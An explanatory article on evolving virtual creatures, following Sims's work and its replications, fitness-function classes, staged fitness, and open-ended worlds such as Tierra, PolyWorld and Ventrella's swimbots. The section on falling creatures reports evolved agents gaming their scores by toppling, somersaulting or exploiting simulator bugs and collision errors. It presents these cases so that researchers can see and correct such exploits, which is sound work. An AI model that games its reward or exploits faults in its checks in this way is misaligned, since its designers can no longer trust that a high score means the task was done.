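Grafting redirects one connection in the first parent to a node in the second, and the child also inherits every node that follows from it. In the sixteen-part example, a graft might redirect one of the two Trunk-to-Leg connections to another creature's flipper, turning all three legs on that side into flippers. A child of crossover or grafting sometimes also mutates, at a lower rate.

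### The cost of a run

A run with 300 creatures and 100 generations involves up to 30,000 trials. At ten seconds each, these add up to about 83 hours of simulated time. Sims used a Connection Machine CM-5, a parallel computer, and a run on 32 processors took around three hours, or 96 processor-hours. Each processor therefore simulated creatures slightly slower than real time, which fits his remark that most trials ran in nearly real time.

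Some trials took longer than others, depending on how complex the creature was and how it moved. To keep all the processors busy, Sims started each new generation before the slowest trials had finished and left those creatures out of that round of reproduction. This may have slightly favoured simple bodies.

By 2000 a parallel computer was no longer necessary. Taylor and Massey ran populations of the same size for 50 to 100 generations on single PCs, mostly with 400 MHz processors, in four to eight hours. Their time steps were 0.05 seconds, coarser than Sims's, which were at most a thirtieth of a second. Krcah (2008) reported that one evolutionary run on a standard PC still typically took several hours or even days.

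Faster computers have not led to correspondingly more complex bodies. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) lists three explanations researchers have suggested: weak genetic encodings, search methods that lose diversity, and environments too simple to reward a complex body.

### The gaits and how Sims chose them

Selection for swimming produced many simple creatures that paddled or wagged a tail. Some runs produced more elaborate swimmers, with a pair of symmetrical flippers, long rows of flippers or limbs for sculling. Several creatures had many segments and swam in a wave motion, like water snakes.

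On land, many simple creatures shuffled or hobbled at fairly high speed. Some walked like lizards on the corners of their blocks, and others waved a limb in the air to rock themselves forward. Some moved like inchworms, pushing or pulling themselves along, while others crawled or walked on one or more legs. A few hopped by raising and lowering arm-like parts. All of them evolved under the same rule, which rewarded horizontal speed.

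Selection for jumping produced less variety. Some light-following swimmers steered with fins, and others changed the angle of their paddles. Some followed the light wherever Sims put it, while others failed to turn when it was in certain places. Sims also moved a water snake onto land and evolved it further until it crawled, so its body was shaped partly by earlier selection in water.

Within one run, a population often converged on similar creatures, although separate runs could reach entirely different gaits. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* describes how bodies can converge too early. A controller adapts to one body, and if that body changes, the controller has to adapt again before the creature can move well. A promising new body may therefore score badly at first and disappear before a suitable controller evolves.

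Because of this convergence, Sims ran many separate evolutions, inspected the most successful creatures from each and showed a selection of them. A few of these evolutions started from the results of earlier ones. The creatures he showed are therefore more varied than the population of a typical run.

Sims does not report the number of runs, the share that failed, or any speeds or distances. He also made no controlled comparisons, such as runs without oscillators, without recursion or with a fixed body. His results show that a score for speed can produce all these gaits in his system, but not how likely each gait is or which features of the system it depends on.

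### Replications with different parts, neurons and motors

Taylor and Massey kept Sims's graph encoding and neuron functions but built bodies from cylinders with rounded ends, which reduced the computation needed for collisions. They also changed the effectors so that a neuron's output set a desired joint angle, as in Reil and Husbands' biped, rather than acting directly as a force. Early experiments indicated that useful movements evolved much faster with these effectors, although Taylor and Massey give no figures.

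Taylor and Massey made new neurons more likely to be oscillators, which helped repeated movement appear. A large proportion of the swimmers were various kinds of snakes, and others kicked with appendages or turned like corkscrews. On land, some creatures crawled with their whole body and others pushed with limbs. Taylor and Massey often checked a run after a few generations and continued it only if its creatures seemed interesting or unusual, so their collection, like Sims's, does not show how common each gait was.

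Miconi and Channon (2005), in *A virtual creatures model for studies in artificial evolution*, reported how often their runs succeeded. They removed several of Sims's features. They used standard neurons with an S-shaped output curve, like those of Beer and Gallagher's insect, and none could oscillate alone. Genotypes could not contain loops, which ruled out recursion, although a node could still produce a mirror-image pair of limbs. All joints were hinges, and the only sensors measured joint angles.

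They evolved populations of 500 creatures and scored each creature by how far it travelled in a fixed direction. Each trial lasted 100 simulated seconds, but scoring began after 12.5 seconds so that a long body could not score well just by falling over. Each run lasted 500,000 cycles, with one new creature and one trial in each.

Thirteen of 15 runs (87%) produced efficient locomotion. Of the other two, one never produced an interesting way of moving, and one began to improve very late and was still clearly below its potential at the end. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is wide, from about 60% to 98%.

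Most runs went through the same three phases. At first no creature had a repeating movement, so each one stopped once its joints reached their limits. Fitness rose quickly after the first oscillation appeared, and the population soon settled on one type of body. Evolution then refined that type until fitness levelled off. Final scores differed noticeably between runs because the populations settled on different gaits. Some creatures crawled on two symmetrical limbs, some undulated like snakes, and others bounced by moving a joint very quickly.

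Miconi and Channon traced the rhythm of a simple crawler by disabling neurons one at a time. Each of its arms has an upper segment that rises and falls and a lower segment that swings back and forth like a foot. The motors control speed instead of force. Let $u$ and $l$ be the angles of the upper and lower joints. For small movements, and leaving out the constant biases, the connections amount to

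$$\frac{du}{dt} = -a\,l, \qquad \frac{dl}{dt} = b\,u$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers that depend on the connection weights. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\frac{d^2u}{dt^2} = -ab\,u$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring, with a period of $2\pi/\sqrt{ab}$. If $a$ and $b$ are both 2 per second, the arm completes a cycle in about 3.1 seconds. The foot moves backwards fastest when the arm is lowest and forwards fastest when the arm is highest, so it pushes against the ground and returns through the air.

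Neither joint could oscillate alone through these connections. The rhythm came from a loop through both motors and both angle sensors, so crawling did not require a ready-made oscillator. Beer and Gallagher's insects with working leg sensors produced their rhythm in much the same way.

Miconi (2007) argues in *The Road to Everywhere* that the oscillators gave Sims's creatures oscillation "for free" and that efficient locomotion was significantly harder to evolve without them. The initial phase without sustained movement supports this, but the two systems are hard to compare directly. Miconi and Channon's runs had almost 17 times as many trials as one of Sims's longer runs, and each trial was ten times as long, but they also used different motors and a different selection method.

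Miconi and Channon found a limitation in the way Sims's encoding mirrors limbs. Both copies of a limb have the same connections to the parent block, so they receive the same signals from the parent, which cannot distinguish the signals they send back. This did not seem to matter for walking in a straight line, and the 2005 system kept the limitation. Miconi later added genetic switches that allow separate wiring. He reports that, according to an anonymous reviewer, Sims had also dealt with the problem, using features he never published. Details missing from Sims's papers made his work harder to replicate.

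In *An Improved System for Artificial Creatures Evolution* (2006), Miconi and Channon extended the set of features and repeated the contest for a cube from Sims's companion paper, *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition* (1994). Miconi considers this work the first complete replication and describes Taylor and Massey's results as limited. The 2005 paper makes a similar judgement of their creatures by visual inspection, but describes that judgement as partly subjective. It proposes a more objective test, comparing limb speed with whole-body speed, because much of the movement is wasted if the limbs move much faster than the body travels.

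In *Evolution of Virtual Catapults*, Chaumont, Egli and Adami stayed closer to Sims, using the same blocks and graph encoding but newer physics engines. When they repeated the selection for walking, they found many of Sims's gaits and a few others. They also varied the population size and the number of generations while keeping their product constant, so each run took about the same computing time. Fitness improved fastest with 300 creatures and 100 generations, the same numbers as in Sims's example. The creatures' final performance depended much more on population size than on the number of generations.

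The replications changed different features of the original system:

| Feature | Sims | Taylor and Massey | Miconi and Channon (2005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | Blocks | Rounded cylinders | Blocks |
| Repeated parts | Recursion and reflection | Recursion and reflection | Reflection only |
| Neurons | 23 functions, including two oscillators | The same functions, with a bias towards oscillators | Two S-shaped functions |
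| Joint drive | Force | Desired angle | Desired speed |

Crawlers and snakes evolved in all three systems, so these gaits do not depend on rectangular blocks, recursion, oscillator neurons or force-based muscles. These features may still affect how quickly a gait evolves or how varied the results are. The joint drive probably has a large effect on speed, given Taylor and Massey's early experiments. Recursion may matter more for long bodies with many similar limbs than for Miconi and Channon's simple crawlers, but their experiments did not test this.

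All three systems allowed mirror-image limbs, so they provide no evidence about what happens without reflection. In a study by Bongard and Paul, described in Taylor and Massey's survey, more symmetrical creatures tended to move more efficiently. This is consistent with a benefit from reflection, but the study measured the symmetry of the evolved bodies and did not compare encodings with and without reflection.

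Each system also simulated realistic forces in three dimensions. Taylor and Massey attribute the beauty of the way Sims's creatures move as much to this accurate physics as to the controllers.

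## Creatures that fell instead of walking, and the design of fitness functions

Lehman and colleagues recount that when Sims first tried to evolve walking, he set fitness to a creature's average ground speed over ten simulated seconds and hoped for limbs or snake-like movements. The creatures instead became tall and rigid and fell over. Some somersaulted as they landed, which kept them moving for longer. To guard against this, Sims later let each land creature settle before he scored its walking, and Miconi and Channon ignored the start of every trial.

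### Speed from falling

A body of mass $m$ whose centre of mass is at height $h$ has potential energy $mgh$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. If a fall turned all of this energy into motion, the speed would be

$$v = \sqrt{2gh}$$

This gives 4.4 m/s for a centre of mass 1 m above the ground and 8.9 m/s for one at 4 m. The creature needs no muscles to reach these speeds, because the program supplies the energy by placing the body upright at the start of the trial.

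Much of the motion in a real fall is downward, so the ground speed is lower. Consider a thin, uniform column of height $H$ that tips over without slipping at its base. The horizontal speed of its centre of mass peaks at $\sqrt{gH}/3$, when the column leans 48 degrees from vertical. For a 2 m column, the peak is about 1.5 m/s. By the time the column lies flat, its centre of mass has moved 1 m sideways, so its average speed over the ten-second trial is 0.1 m/s.

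If fitness rewards speed, a creature that shuffles along at 3 cm per second scores 0.03. A 4 m column that falls over scores 0.2, which is a good score in an early generation, and a single mutation that lengthens a block can produce it. Better shuffling may require changes to several joints and to the timing between them. Selection for speed can therefore favour taller bodies for many generations before any creature has a useful gait.

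In a 60-second trial, the 2 m column would average less than 0.02 m/s and score below the shuffler. But longer trials would slow down the evolutionary run, as they would have for the swimmers that pushed off once.

Sims solved the problem by first running the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the centre of mass reached a stable minimum height. Without friction, nothing can push the body sideways, so its centre of mass drops straight down. The scored trial then starts after the body has lost the potential energy of its initial stance. The settling phase removes only falls that need no muscle force, so in principle a tall body on a broad, stable base could stay upright through it and then push itself over.

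Height was also an advantage in Sims's contest for a cube. Some creatures grew very tall and won by falling onto the cube before their opponents could reach it. Sims made taller creatures start further back.

### Two scores for jumping

Peter Krcah, working on a different simulation platform, selected creatures for jumping as high as possible. Lehman and colleagues describe two of his fitness functions and how creatures exploited each one.

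The first score was the greatest height reached by the creature's centre of gravity. It produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. It occasionally produced a tall tower that scored well without moving, because its centre of gravity was high from the start.

Krcah then measured how far the block that had started closest to the ground rose during the trial. A motionless tower scores nothing on this measure. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall, and their scores were almost ten times higher than before. When Krcah watched them, he saw that their bodies were a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the somersault swung the foot high into the air.

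The table compares three creatures on both scores and a third. The jumper's height and leap match Krcah's figures, but the other lengths are invented.

| Creature | Peak height of centre of gravity (cm) | Peak height of the block that started lowest (cm) | Rise of centre of gravity above its starting height (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumper, 15 cm tall, leaps 7 cm | 14.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Motionless tower, 100 cm tall | 50 | 0 | 0 |
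| Top-heavy pole, 100 cm tall, somersaults | 80 | 70 | About 0 |

The third score ranks the jumper first, but a long creature that starts flat on the ground could also score well by standing up, which raises its centre of gravity without a jump. To prevent this, the experimenter could require every part of the body to be off the ground when the score is measured. Someone has to anticipate or see each exploit before it can be corrected. In Krcah's second experiment, judging by the numbers alone, jumping seemed to have improved greatly.

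### Faults in the simulator

A tower that topples in the simulator would also topple in a laboratory, and a top-heavy pole could probably swing its foot into the air there too. These movements are physically possible, so the fault is in how the fitness function scores them. Other creatures moved in ways that no physical body could, because the simulator calculated their motion incorrectly. An experimenter can often distinguish the two cases by repeating a trial with much smaller time steps. The score for a fall stays about the same, while a movement that depends on calculation errors slows down or stops.

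In Sims's swimming experiments, some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds. According to Lehman and colleagues, the simulator at first used a simple Euler method, which was accurate enough for typical motion but accumulated errors when parts moved fast. In its most basic form, this method treats the speed and acceleration at the start of a time step as constant for the whole step. For a part that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, each step multiplies the energy by

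$$1 + (\omega\,\Delta t)^2$$

where $\omega$ is the rate of the swing in radians per second and $\Delta t$ is the length of the step. The true factor is 1, since an ideal spring neither gains nor loses energy. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a part that takes about three seconds per swing ($\omega = 2$) gains 4% in energy over one second. A part that swings about three times per second ($\omega = 20$) gains 4% in every step, and after one second it has about 50 times the energy it started with. Drag would absorb some of this energy, but a creature that pushes against the water with the twitching part can use the rest to swim.

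The simulator in Sims's published work used a more accurate method, which estimated the error in each step and adjusted the step length accordingly.

Collisions caused further errors. When Sims selected for jumping, some creatures touched the corners of two of their body parts together, which triggered a bug that threw them into the air. Others grew paddles and moved by hitting themselves with them, which worked because the simulator did not conserve momentum correctly.

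Nick Cheney and colleagues found a less direct exploit when they evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator set the length of the time step by the number of cells in the body, with shorter steps for bodies with more cells because these were assumed to be less stable. Evolution produced bodies with only a few cells, which ran with long steps. Their lowest cells could sink into the ground between steps, before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed them out with a corrective force, and the creatures vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor.

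A cell moving down at 1 m/s can sink 1 mm into the ground in a one-millisecond step and 10 mm in a ten-millisecond step. If the corrective force works like a spring, its energy grows with the square of the depth, so the longer step gives the cell up to 100 times as much energy on the way out. Cheney and colleagues increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the time step was calculated, and did not need to change the score.

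These stories show that exploits can arise in several kinds of simulator, but not how often they do. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 of them as a "greatest hits" collection. They believe that a mismatch between the intended goal and the actual score is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises researchers. Estimating the rate would require counting all runs, including those where nothing odd happened and those where nobody noticed an exploit.

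### Classes of fitness function

*Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) classifies fitness functions by how much the designer must already know about the solution. The survey mostly covers experiments that ended with a physical robot. Many of these robots had wheels, so some of the examples below are about driving instead of walking.

| Class | Knowledge supplied by the designer | What the score measures | Example |
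|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very high | Agreement with recorded correct outputs | Copying the motor commands a person gave while steering the robot |
| Behavioural | High | How the robot moves | Number of strides, reduced for tilting, scraping the floor or overloading the motors |
| Functional incremental | Moderate to high | A simple ability, then a harder one | Walking distance, then distance walked before hitting an obstacle |
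| Tailored | Moderate | A result, often combined with features of the movement | Distance walked by a biped, minus a penalty for downward movement of the torso |
| Environmental incremental | Moderate | Performance in increasingly difficult surroundings | Reaching a goal past a single wall, then past a dead end |
| Competitive | Very low to moderate | Performance against other robots | Time before a pursuing robot touches the one it is chasing |
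| Aggregate | Very low | The result alone | Distance walked on a treadmill |

Sims's original score for walking was aggregate because it measured only speed. The settling phase moves it slightly toward the tailored class. Macinnes and Di Paolo (2004), who evolved robots built from LEGO and servo motors, scored distance after a similar phase, and Nelson and colleagues describe that score as technically tailored. The salamander's fitness function is more clearly tailored because it has an extra term for using all four limbs.

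Nick Jakobi (1998) used a more detailed fitness function to evolve walking and obstacle avoidance for an eight-legged robot. It rewarded moving forward when the path was clear, turning when a side sensor detected an object, and backing away after a bump. Although the controllers worked on the physical robot, Nelson and colleagues conclude that the method was a roundabout way of programming a known solution. The search still had to find a way to drive the legs, but Jakobi had already decided how the robot should respond to each obstacle.

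The classification covers only the knowledge that designers build into the score. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that designers also influence the solution through their choice of sensors, motors, surroundings and starting conditions. Chernova and Veloso (2004), for example, scored the gaits of Sony's four-legged AIBO robot by average speed alone and evolved gaits 20% faster than the best hand-tuned ones. But the search adjusted only 12 gait parameters, so the designers had already specified much of the movement.

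Different robots and controllers also make it hard to compare scores across studies. Gomi and Ide (1998) used the stride-counting score from the table and got efficient gaits within 50 generations. Earon and colleagues (2000) scored a six-legged robot only by its distance on a treadmill and got working gaits after 23 generations, with a population of 30 controllers. A detailed score is therefore not always necessary for walking, but these results don't show that a plain score is faster.

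Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues (2000) compared fitness functions more directly, testing four on the same box-pushing task. They reported that the simplest function, which contained the least information about how to push a box, produced the best solutions. Nelson and colleagues caution that the result was not statistically strong enough to generalize.

### Fitness space and a worked example

Floreano and Urzelai, in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, propose a framework called fitness space for designing fitness functions and comparing experiments. It places each function on three scales:

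- Functional to behavioural: whether the function rates how the controller operates, for example through wheel speeds, or what the robot achieves.
- Explicit to implicit: whether the function has many terms and conditions or only a few.
- External to internal: whether an outside observer has to take the measurements or the robot can take them with its own sensors.

In fitness space, "behavioural" means almost the opposite of what it means in the survey by Nelson and colleagues, where it refers to scores for how a robot moves. By the fitness-space definitions, the distance covered by one of Sims's creatures is behavioural, implicit and external. This external measurement is easy in a simulator, which stores the position of every block, but a physical robot may need an overhead camera or a treadmill.

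A score by Floreano and Mondada (1996) lies near the other end of the first scale. They used it to evolve neural networks that drove a small two-wheeled robot, the Khepera, around a looped corridor. At each moment the robot earned

$$f = V\,\bigl(1 - \sqrt{\Delta v}\bigr)\,(1 - i)$$

and its fitness was the average over the trial. $V$ is the average speed of the two wheels, regardless of direction. $\Delta v$ is the difference between their speeds, with direction taken into account, and $i$ is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, which rises as the robot approaches a wall. All three run from 0 to 1.

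| Movement | $V$ | $\Delta v$ | $i$ | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spins on the spot in the open | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stands still in the open | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drives straight along the corridor | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| Drives straight with a wall very close | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| Drives in a shallow curve | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.58 |

Without the middle factor, the spinning robot would score 1.0 and beat the one that drives along the corridor. Floreano and Mondada's formula rules out this obvious exploit in advance. The formula multiplies the factors, so a robot must do reasonably well on all of them to score highly. If the formula added them instead, a robot standing still in the open would score 2.0 out of 3, against 2.7 for the one driving straight.

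The square root heavily penalizes even slight turns. In the shallow curve, a speed difference of 0.04 lowers the score by 20%. Lund and Miglino (1996) used a similar formula but squared the difference, so the same curve lowers the score by only 0.16%. Both teams evolved robots that could drive around without hitting the walls.

In a second experiment, Floreano and Mondada removed the middle factor from the score and gave the robot a simulated battery that ran down. A light marked a charging station beside a wall. The robots evolved to return to the station, although the score had no term for charging. A robot with an empty battery could not move, so it lost the speed that the score rewarded, and spinning in the open was no longer a good strategy. In fitness space, this score is more implicit than the first, because the battery partly replaced the missing factor by discouraging spinning.

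Floreano and Urzelai later used an even plainer score in a task with two steps. The robot had to drive over a black area to switch on a lamp, then cross the arena and stay on a grey area under the lamp. Fitness was the share of 500 control cycles that the robot spent on the grey area with the lamp on. A robot that switched on the lamp but never reached the grey area scored zero.

### The bootstrap problem

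Such a score lets the robot solve the task in any way, but it can also leave evolution with nothing to select. If every controller in the first generation scores zero, the program can only choose parents at random. Researchers call this the bootstrap problem. If one random controller in 10,000 can complete a task, a population of 100 has about a 1% chance of including one that scores. Floreano and Urzelai's two-step task did produce successful robots. The small arena probably helped, because a robot moving almost at random could sometimes cross both areas.

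Distance is an easier starting point because even small movements earn partial credit. A creature that twitches and moves 1 cm scores higher than one that does not move. This helps explain why such a simple score has so often been enough for locomotion. It also helps explain the falling creatures, since a fall covers more distance than a twitch and so scores higher.

Partial credit does not always lead towards a good solution. Nelson and colleagues describe a robot scored by how close it gets to a light. In a maze, the shortest route to the light may start by leading away from it, and a robot that takes this route loses fitness at first. Reil and Husbands' extra reward for cyclic activity helped because walking is cyclic. If a designer is wrong about the solution, such a reward could steer the population away from it.

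Later benchmarks for simulated walkers often include a similar hint, a bonus for each time step the body stays upright. Novelty search instead selects creatures for behaving differently from earlier ones, regardless of their score.

### Staged fitness

Many researchers have tried to keep the final score simple by giving the population easier tasks first. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994) did this with a camera hanging from a movable frame. They first rewarded it for moving away from one wall, then for approaching a target on the opposite wall, and finally for approaching a triangle while avoiding a rectangle. Each stage started from the best controller from the previous stage. After three stages of 20 generations each, the controllers could identify the triangle and move towards it.

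That experiment changed the score from stage to stage, whereas Nakamura (2000) kept the score the same and changed the starting conditions. A simulated robot had to find a peg, pick it up and drop it outside an arena, and its fitness depended only on how quickly it finished. In the first stage it already held the peg, so it only had to drive to the edge and let go. In the second stage the peg lay directly in front of its gripper, and in the third the robot started at a random position. The stages lasted 100, 400 and 100 generations, and the best controllers could then perform the whole task.

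Stefano Nolfi (1997) had evolved nearly the same behaviour with a very complex score. According to Nelson and colleagues, that score allowed only one overall solution, in which the robot wanders until it detects a peg, picks it up, goes to the edge and drops it. Nakamura's score did not prescribe these steps, but he still had to know a workable order for learning them to choose his stages. He also tested his controllers only in simulation, while Nolfi's worked on a physical robot.

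A preliminary score can be dropped once it is no longer needed. Nelson and Grant (2006) evolved robot teams that searched a maze for each other's goal. If at least one controller in the population won a game, they scored all the controllers by wins, draws and losses. If none did, they scored them by distance travelled, with penalties for getting stuck and for motor commands beyond the robot's limits. After 450 generations, the best controllers could compete with hand-designed ones. The researchers also compared increasingly difficult mazes with a single maze and found no clear advantage for either.

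The order of the stages can also affect the result. *Simultaneous incremental neuroevolution of motor control, navigation and object manipulation* (Stanton, 2017) tested several orders on simulated three-dimensional creatures with fixed bodies. Stanton found that populations evolved in stages can lose abilities that the current task no longer tests (forgetting). They can also reach a point where differences in score no longer guide selection towards better creatures (loss of gradient). Populations that repeatedly went through the full range of difficulty did better than those that moved steadily from easy to hard or faced the hardest task from the start.

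## Artificial worlds without a stated goal

The fitness functions described so far ranked creatures by a measure the experimenter chose, usually distance or speed. Some researchers dropped the ranking and let creatures reproduce or die according to what happened to them in a simulated world. Sims's 1994 contest, in which creatures competed for a cube, lies between the two approaches because each creature received a score, but that score depended on its opponent.

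### Sims's contest for a cube

Two block creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and had eight seconds to gain control of it. The program then measured the shortest distance from each creature's surface to the centre of the cube. If these distances are $d_1$ and $d_2$, the first creature's fitness is

$$f_1 = 1 + \frac{d_2 - d_1}{d_1 + d_2}$$

and the second creature's is $2 - f_1$. A creature that ends 0.5 m from the cube scores 1.5 if its opponent is 1.5 m away, but only 0.33 if its opponent is 0.1 m away. It can raise its score by getting closer or by keeping the other creature off. If both touched the cube, the one that surrounded it more scored higher.

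With a relative score, the choice of opponents matters. If all 300 creatures in a population competed against each other, one generation would take 44,850 contests, or about 100 hours of simulated time. Pairing them at random takes only 150 contests, but a creature's score then depends heavily on the opponent it gets. A knockout tournament finds a winner in 299 contests but doesn't rank the others fairly. Sims got the results he found most interesting when every creature competed against the best one from the previous generation, which also takes 299 contests. He had to judge this by eye because the two scores in a contest always average 1, however skilled the creatures are.

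Most of his runs used two species that bred separately and competed only with each other. Each species therefore had to adapt to changes in the other, a process called co-evolution. Some species took many generations to reach the cube, while others had a fairly successful strategy within 10 or 20. The creatures crawled like inchworms, rolled, or reached out while falling forward onto the cube, and a few walked on leg-like parts.

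Once both species could reach the cube, counter-strategies appeared. Some creatures pushed their opponent away, some knocked the cube aside and followed it, and others covered it up. The lead changed many times in some runs, while in others one species stayed ahead. In at least one of these, the losing species never found an effective counter-strategy.

Sims then matched the best creatures from different runs against each other. The overall winner swept the cube aside with one arm and caught it with the other. It narrowly beat an arm-like creature that used its light sensors to follow the cube. A larger creature could walk away with the cube but lost to faster opponents. A crab-like one walked forward competently but continued past the cube and over its opponent, a failure to stop that Sims's score for walking speed would not have penalized.

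In *Karl Sims -- Virtual Creatures*, the ecologist Thomas Ray (1996) sees the contest as a loosening of the fitness function, because the evolving opponent determines much of a creature's fitness. Ray had already built a world with no fitness function.

### Programs that copy themselves

Ray's Tierra, from the early 1990s, contains computer programs that copy themselves within a shared memory. They compete for processor time and space, and random mutations alter some of the copies. No rule scores the programs, but selection can still favour short ones, because a program that needs half as many instructions as another to copy itself can leave twice as many copies in the same processor time.

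Parasites also evolved in Tierra. They lacked the instructions for copying themselves and ran those of neighbouring programs instead, so they could reproduce only where hosts were available. However, Tierra's programs have no bodies, so they cannot show whether this kind of selection produces movement.

### PolyWorld's energy budget and senses

Larry Yaeger of Apple Computer built a world in which creatures have to find food and mates. Yaeger, in *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*, describes a flat plane where food grows at random and barriers sometimes block the way. Each creature has seven possible actions: eating, mating, fighting, moving forward, turning, changing its field of view and lighting up the front of its body. One neuron controls each action, and every action uses energy. The total cost of a time step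 is

$$E = s\left(\sum_{b=1}^{7} c_b\,a_b + E_{\text{neural}} + E_0\right)$$

where $a_b$ is the activation of the neuron for action $b$, from 0 to 1, and $c_b$ is the cost of that action at full activation. $E_{\text{neural}}$ rises with the number of neurons and connections, $E_0$ is a fixed drain, and $s$ is the creature's strength. Strong creatures do more damage in fights but pay more for everything they do.

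Suppose that moving uses up to 0.5 units of energy per step, eating uses up to 0.1, and the brain and the fixed drain together use 0.4. A creature of strength 1 that runs at full speed with its eating neuron fully on uses 1.0 unit per step. At a tenth of that speed it uses 0.55. Running saves energy overall only if it leads to food at least 1.8 times as often, so the value of movement depends on the energy rates and the food supply, both of which Yaeger set.

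A creature that runs out of energy dies and turns into food. An attack drains only one of the victim's two energy stores, so the victim can die with plenty of food value left for the attacker.

The program gives each creature vision by drawing the scene from its position and feeding one row of pixels into its neural network. The network also receives the creature's energy level and a random number. A creature looks redder when its fighting neuron is active and bluer when its mating neuron is active, and other creatures can see these colors.

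The genes set the number of neurons, how densely groups of them connect, and how fast the connections learn. The connection weights themselves start at random and change during life by a Hebbian rule, which depends on whether two neurons are active together:

$$s_{ij} \leftarrow s_{ij} + \eta\,(a_i - 0.5)(a_j - 0.5)$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta = 0.1$, activations of 0.9 and 0.8 raise the weight by 0.012, while activations of 0.9 and 0.2 lower it by the same amount.

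PolyWorld's creatures have no limbs. The whole body moves forward at a speed proportional to the activation of the movement neuron, so no gait can evolve. Evolution and learning can affect only the timing, speed and direction of a creature's movement.

### Joggers, cannibals and dervishes

In an early PolyWorld where a creature that crossed one edge reappeared at the opposite one, a population of "frenetic joggers" took over. They ran straight ahead at full speed, always ready to eat and mate, and bumped into enough food and partners to survive and reproduce. Where the edges were walls, "edge runners" circled the world along them, because they could eat the food left by runners that had died there and easily meet mates. When Yaeger made the edges deadly, creatures called "dervishes" evolved. They turned rapidly, which kept them away from the edges but still brought them into contact with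 food and each other.

Yaeger's "indolent cannibals" hardly travelled. They stayed near their parents and offspring, mated with them, killed them and ate them. In early versions of the program, parents did not have to supply their offspring's energy, so every birth added food to the world. After Yaeger corrected this, the behaviour occurred only in occasional outbreaks near corners. It still appeared when he removed the food that corpses left behind, and he concluded that its main benefit had been a ready supply of mates.

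Later populations responded more to their surroundings. Some creatures sped up when they saw something, fled from attackers or fought back, and slowed down at food. In the most recent run Yaeger reports, creatures sought out food and circled it, and some followed others in small swarms. Vision must have guided this behaviour, but he had not analysed the networks to find out how. He also kept changing the program between runs, so comparisons between populations are not controlled.

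Yaeger used a fitness function at the start of many runs. It gave credit for eating, mating, living long, dying with energy in reserve and moving. If too few creatures survived, the program bred new ones from the fittest so far, and it stopped once births sustained the population. Some runs never needed this help, and others never became self-sustaining. In runs where the program intervened, selection had already favoured movement before the stage without a score began.

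### Swimming to reach food and mates

The creatures of Jeffrey Ventrella, an artificial-life programmer, had to evolve the swimming movement itself. Ventrella (1996), in *Sexual Swimmers*, describes jointed two-dimensional figures in a virtual pond and equates fitness with reproduction. In a later version, which Ventrella describes in *GenePool*, each "swimbot" has between two and ten parts that swing back and forth. The description corresponds to an angle for part $k$ of

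$$\theta_k(t) = r_k + A_k \sin(2\pi f t + \varphi_k)$$

For each part, the genes set the length, thickness, resting angle $r_k$, size of the swing $A_k$ and timing of the swing $\varphi_k$. One more gene sets the frequency $f$ for the whole body. A part pushes the body more when it moves broadside through the water, like a canoe paddle, than when it slides along its own length. Evolution has to find a body and a combination of strokes that turn the built-in rhythm into swimming.

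The program also gives each swimbot a target, which is a food bit when its energy is low and a mate when it has enough. The program measures the angle between the swimbot's heading and the direction of its target, and further genes determine how this angle changes the size and timing of each stroke. Ventrella did not specify how swimbots should turn, and he found the evolved solutions hard to describe.

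Energy circulates between the swimbots, the food and the surrounding fluid, and each parent gives half of its energy to its offspring. A run begins with 200 random swimbots, most of them poor swimmers, in a disk crowded with food. The crowding gives the slightly better swimmers a chance to reach food or a mate before they starve, but sometimes the whole population still dies.

*Attractiveness vs. Efficiency*, a paper on experiments with the same kind of swimmer, explains why efficient swimming spreads even though nobody scores the swimmers. A wasteful swimmer gets hungry often, so it spends more of its life looking for food and less of it mating. If a food bit provides 50 units of energy and takes 100 steps to reach, a swimmer that uses 0.4 units per step gets 125 steps out of each bit and has 25 left for pursuing mates. One that uses 0.1 units per step gets 500 steps and has 400 left.

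Those experiments began with 1,000 swimmers and 2,000 food bits. In a typical run, the last of the first generation died of old age at 40,000 time steps. Local families then multiplied, ate much of the food around them and shrank. When swimmers had no mate preference, energy efficiency usually kept rising for another 100,000 to 500,000 steps before levelling off. One evolved swimmer propelled itself mainly with two paddle-like parts.

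### What mate preference did to swimming

Ventrella's 1996 swimmers inherited a favourite colour and chose the mate that showed the most of it. *Attractiveness vs. Efficiency* describes a variant in which large, fast-moving parts of the favourite colour were especially attractive. Ventrella expected this preference to hold swimming back. Individual parts became larger and moved more, but energy efficiency rose as fast as it did without mate preference. The paper attributes this to big, vigorous strokes often being both attractive and efficient.

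In further runs, the experimenter fixed one preference for the whole population:

| Preferred feature | Bodies and swimming that evolved |
|---|---|
| Massiveness | Thick bodies that swam slowly |
| Movement | Large, vigorous strokes |
| Openness | Spread-out bodies with an exaggerated recovery stroke |
| Length | Long bodies with few branches, which first paddled with a small end part and later undulated |
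| Lack of movement | Two-part bodies that hardly moved |

The preference for stillness made the swimmers less energy-efficient than in most other runs, but the population rose sharply. *Attractiveness vs. Efficiency* suggests that the swimmers lived long because they used little energy, so the few that moved were surrounded by potential mates. With mates so close, even poor swimmers could reproduce.

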